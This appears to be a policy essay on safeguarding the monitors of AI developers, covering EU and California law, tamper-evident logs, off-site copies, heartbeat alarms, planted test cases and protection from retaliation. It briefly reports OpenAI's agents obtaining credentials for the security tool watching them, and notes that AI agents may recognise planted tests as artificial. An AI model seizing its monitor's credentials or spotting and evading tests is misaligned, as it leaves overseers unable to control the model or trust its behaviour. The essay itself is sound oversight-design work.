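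The EU has punished at least one platform for keeping outsiders from its data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted to study the platform's public data, and partly for misleading account badges and a deficient archive of advertisements.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less strict. Developers who sign it agree to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

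### What American law offers

California's SB 53 protects employees at AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report the developer if they reasonably believe it is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report, so the employee should win if the motive remains unclear. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This protects the people who make them but also keeps their warnings from the public.

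SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power over the problem, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, would therefore probably need another legal ground to challenge the dismissal. The threshold is also high. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state law defines catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. An employee who knew only that nobody was reading the alarms might reasonably hesitate to report it.

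*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois (SB 315). Under this approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the developers' claims.

The two newer Californian laws concern the people who would check AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says verifiers must remain independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 adds a state register of AI auditors. Neither law will have much effect for a while. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To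 Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the register.

Legislators weakened SB 813 before they passed it. Amendments of 24 August removed a planned state commission and minimum safety standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire a verifier. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the amendments but still thought the framework premature.

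Anthropic had asked for something stronger. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the company's June proposal for a law that would make developers of advanced models engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise face few limits on what they published, even about how the developer treated them. That freedom is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later insistence on approving reports by evaluators new to the company.

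The White House accord also relies on companies' goodwill, since a company could dismiss its assessor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

### California's November proposal

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to consider tougher AI rules, including one that would require leading developers to host a verifier in their offices, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November.

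California proposes continuous assessment by state-licensed verifiers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release, says that the checks would cover training, development and deployment. If this had been law in the summer, METR and Redwood's 61-page report on OpenAI's monitor would presumably have gone to the state as well as to the company.

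According to CalMatters, the proposal would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise, and recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers itself instead of letting developers hire them. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The proposal would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

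State assignment has better evidence than most of these ideas because random assignment was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal, to pool the money in one body that would accredit and fund evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the federation compares the present arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment.

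Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This is a real drawback of compulsory checks, but a voluntary assessor needs the company's consent to look at all. The shortage of evaluators may be a bigger problem. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin strongly supports the proposal but concedes that there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

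The proposal will also take time to become law, if it ever does. Legislators return on 7 December, and a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Companies could then challenge the law in court, for instance by arguing that California is regulating beyond its borders.

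### Logs that show tampering

Legal penalties come after the damage and depend on evidence that the monitored party may control. A monitor's most basic built-in protection is therefore a log that nobody can secretly rewrite.

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from text. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry in the log contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 reads "payment 101, alarm raised" and entry 2 reads "alarm closed by reviewer" and includes entry 1's fingerprint. If someone later changes entry 1 to "no alarm", its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 2. To conceal the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry too.

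An administrator with full access could do this in seconds. The log is therefore safe only if someone outside regularly receives the latest fingerprint. If an outsider receives it every hour, the administrator can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. If each entry includes some random data, the outsider can learn practically nothing about the contents from the fingerprint, so a company can share it without revealing secrets.

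These logs protect the evidence that later detection and escalation depend on. They can't ensure that every event is recorded, because an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the chain. Daniel Berulis alleged that managers at the American labour board told staff not to keep records of the new accounts, and a chain of fingerprints would not have revealed the missing records.

The best evidence comes from the certificates that prove a website's identity. Private companies issue them, and a false certificate can help someone impersonate a bank or an email service. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers enter certificates in public logs built from fingerprints of this kind. In September 2015, Google discovered from these logs that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had produced a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated itself and reported 23 improper test certificates.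 Google searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec then disclosed another 164 for existing websites and 2,458 for unregistered web addresses, which meant it had first reported less than 1% of the eventual total.

The logs worked because Google had a strong interest in reading them and enough power over Symantec to demand answers. Even a perfect log would not have deterred Symantec if nobody read it. Google's power came from its browser, which could refuse Symantec's certificates and eventually did.

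### Copies and second monitors

A fingerprint can show that someone has altered a record but can't restore the original. Restoring it requires a copy held by another organisation, on machines for which the monitored party has no password. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the security tool that was watching them, so a copy that the same credentials can open would offer little protection. Keeping a copy elsewhere also protects the evidence needed for detection. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this design, because Hugging Face's own records of the break-in helped connect the attack to OpenAI.

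Companies object that copies can leak. One answer is to encrypt the copy and split the key among the company, a regulator and a court, so that any two of them can open it together but none can alone. The company then can't block an inquiry that the other two support, and a thief who breaks into one of the three can't read the copy. This adds some delay, which matters little for an investigation but makes the copy useless for stopping an attack in progress.

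A second monitor protects detection only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations. If their mistakes were all independent, two monitors would together miss 1%. But if 2% of violations slip past every monitor for the same reason, perhaps because they all read the same incomplete log, and their other mistakes are independent, two monitors miss about 2.7% and three miss about 2.1%. The third monitor adds so little that the money would be better spent on fixing the log.

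Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than independent mistakes would explain. The experiment didn't involve monitors, but it suggests that two teams with the same instructions may share blind spots even if they work separately. It is safer to use monitors that rely on different evidence, such as one that reads an AI agent's reasoning and another that watches the network.

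### Notice when a monitor disappears

American securities rules include a good model for an automatic warning. When a listed company's external auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days. The company must also describe certain disagreements with the auditor over roughly the past two years, and the auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with that description, so investors get both accounts. When OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, the public got the researchers' account only because they published their own letter.

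EU law gives monitors partial protection. Organisations must give regulators their data protection officer's contact details, and very large platforms must also name their head of compliance, so a regulator could notice a change. But the organisation does not have to explain it. A stronger rule would require the organisation to give a reason for the change and let the departing officer reply.

A warning of this kind protects every step of monitoring, since removing the monitor can disable them all. It makes attacking the monitor riskier only if someone who receives it can reverse the removal. The American inspectors general who were removed had a notice rule and a judge's ruling in their favour, but they did not get their jobs back.

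Monitoring software can send an outsider a short signed message every hour, so that a missing message raises an alarm. This mainly protects coverage. If one message in a thousand goes missing by accident, the outsider will get about nine false alarms a year. Waiting for two missing messages in a row would cut that to less than one a century if the accidents were independent, but would give an attacker an extra hour before the alarm. Real outages tend to last longer than an hour, so false alarms would be more frequent than that.

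A message that only confirms the software is running can mislead. It would probably not have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, which affected only one stream of traffic. The message would also need to include how many exchanges the software had checked in each stream, so that a zero would stand out.

Human assessors can give a similar warning when someone withholds evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the terms that Apollo Research announced for its work at OpenAI. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know roughly what is missing.

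### Testing whether the monitor is looking

A monitor that is still in place and sends all the expected messages may have stopped checking. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, showed how an owner can give the monitor an incentive to check, even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see the result.

An earlier version, *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether the money matches the bills. She has no time to check. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can report it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

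Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't be sure which answer will get him paid unless he counts the money.

Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth 1, and Ann takes money one night in ten. If Bob never counts and always reports a match, he will be right nine times out of ten. If he is paid *w* only when his report is right, counting is worth *w* − 1 to him and guessing is worth 0.9*w*. He therefore counts only if *w* is at least 10, which is ten times what the effort is worth.

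Rahman's general version is cheaper because it pays more for the rarer answer. If *m* is the share of ordinary nights, a correct report of a match earns 1/m and a correct report of a planted mismatch earns 1/(1 − m). With *m* = 0.9, these payments are about 1.11 and 10. Bob's average pay for counting is

0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 2,

which leaves him 1 after his effort. Guessing the same answer every night also earns him 1, so he has no reason not to count, and a slightly higher payment would make him prefer it. Ann now pays about 2 a night instead of 10.

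The uneven payments also help when there are real thieves. Suppose a waiter steals on a fifth of the ordinary nights. Real mismatches then occur on 18% of all nights and planted ones on 10%. If Ann paid the same wage for either answer, a Bob who found a mismatch would do better to keep quiet, since it would more likely be a real theft, and on those nights she pays only for silence. With payments of 10 and 1.11, reporting every mismatch earns him five times as much as hiding it. (Ann would have to raise both payments by about a quarter to keep him counting, because he earns nothing on the nights of real thefts.)

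A bank could plant fake illicit payments in the same way. If the bank in the earlier example added 20 fake cases to the 2,000 or so alarms that its staff review each month, a reviewer who closed everything unread would miss all 20. A reviewer who skipped a random tenth of the alarms would still have an 88% chance of missing at least one. The fake cases would add about 1% to the staff's work, less than many other protections would. Planted cases can test every step from coverage to escalation, but not correction, because nobody can correct a violation that never happened.

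Many organisations already use this method. Rahman mentions American airport security, where tests range from pictures of bombs on the X-ray screen to real weapons that testers try to smuggle through. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Such tests can reveal failures. In 2015 the press reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got mock explosives or weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The widespread use of these tests doesn't prove that they make anyone more careful, however.

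The method fails if the waiter knows when Ann has taken the money and tells Bob, because both can then stop working, a weakness that Rahman acknowledges. Rahman's analysis also implies that the monitored party can't set the test. Very rare tests need very large payments (with one planted case in a thousand, the reward for finding it would be 1,000), which few employers could promise. An AI agent or monitor may also recognise that a case is artificial. Anthropic considered this a likely weakness of the situations it staged for its models.

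### Making retaliation harder to aim

A monitor still needs protection when it reports what it has found. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an owner who relies on a monitor's reports while the monitored party threatens to retaliate against the monitor. If the owner intervenes only after a report, any intervention shows that the monitor reported. The paper concludes that the owner should respond less predictably, so that an intervention reveals less about what the monitor did.

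For example, suppose retaliation would mean a loss of 25 for the monitor, and the monitored party retaliates whenever the owner inspects. If the owner inspects after every report and never otherwise, the monitor loses 25 by reporting. If the owner inspects in 70% of cases after a report and 30% without one, reporting raises the risk of retaliation by only 40 percentage points, so the expected loss is 10. In the earlier example of bribery, this was the highest loss at which the monitor would still report. This protects escalation, but the owner ignores 30% of reports and makes many inspections that no report prompted. The evidence for this approach is mathematical, and an owner should not ignore a report of immediate danger to protect its source.

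### Who monitors the monitors?

Someone has to plant the cases, hold the copies and receive the alarms, and that person could be lazy or corrupt too. Adding another monitor only moves the problem up a level. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proves that monitoring is impossible if monitors have no ethical motives, each watches the next in a chain, rewards and punishments are limited, and any two neighbours can strike a corrupt bargain.

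Rahman is more encouraging about a related worry, that the monitor will be lazy. Suppose Bob finds an easier way to count that Ann could never distinguish from proper counting, whatever happened to the till. His reports must then depend on the money in exactly the same way, so the easier method catches thieves just as well and Ann can let him use it. The same reasoning applies to any even easier method that she can't distinguish from that one. Because the number of methods is finite, this process must end at a method with no easier substitute that she can't distinguish from it. Ann can therefore detect and punish any cheating that would make a difference to her. But this argument covers only a lazy Bob and an honest owner, not the bribery between neighbours that Strulovici's result depends on.

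The problem Strulovici describes may be avoidable where his assumptions don't hold. Most monitors have at least some ethical motives, and several of the American inspectors reported findings that they must have known could get them fired. Monitors also don't have to be arranged in a chain. If a verifier reports to a regulator, a court and the public at the same time, anyone who wants to suppress the findings has to bargain with all three. Monitoring can also end with people who bear the losses themselves, such as Ann, who doesn't need to be paid to care about her till.

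In the chain of AI oversight, neighbours often know each other. *Trust but Verify* had contributors from Transluce and GovAI, among others. By the time it was published, one contributor had joined Anthropic, another had moved to the state office that receives reports of AI incidents, and one of the paper's advisers had joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and a small field can't avoid such moves. But an official may find it awkward to penalise a former co-author, which is one more reason to publish findings beyond this circle.

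### Monitors who abuse their position

Monitors need access to secrets, and some misuse it. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, passed confidential suspicious activity reports to a journalist at BuzzFeed News. She saw herself as a whistleblower, but a judge sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. BuzzFeed and its partners used more than 2,000 such reports to show how large banks had kept moving suspicious money, which was plainly of public interest. But the reports also named people who had not been charged with a crime, and banks may write less frankly if they expect their suspicions to appear in the news.

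The measures that protect monitors can also restrain them. A tamper-evident log can record every file a monitor opens, and someone outside the monitor's office can check whether there was a reason to open it. Read-only access limits the damage that a dishonest monitor, or a thief with the monitor's password, can do. The GDPR combines the officer's protection from dismissal with a duty of secrecy. None of this would have stopped Edwards, who was entitled to see reports and could photograph a screen. A good log makes such a person easier to find, but it also makes an honest whistleblower easier to find, so whoever runs the monitored system should not control the log.

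A protected monitor may also be bad at the job. European law allows for this, as the Leistritz judgment shows. *GDPR questions and answers*, from the Polish consultancy ODO 24, says legal commentators generally read the ban on penalties as covering only duties the officer performs properly. In California, the June version of SB 813 would have had the state commission consider specific grounds before suspending or striking off an auditor, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These included false statements in reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that cast doubt on the auditor's competence.

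Vague grounds for removing a verifier, such as incompetence, are risky because a government that disliked a finding could call the verifier incompetent. Testing verifiers with planted faults would provide better evidence. If one misses 15 of 20 planted faults while others find most of them, the state has a reason to remove it that does not depend on whom it was investigating, as long as neither the developer nor the official who wants it removed chose the faults.
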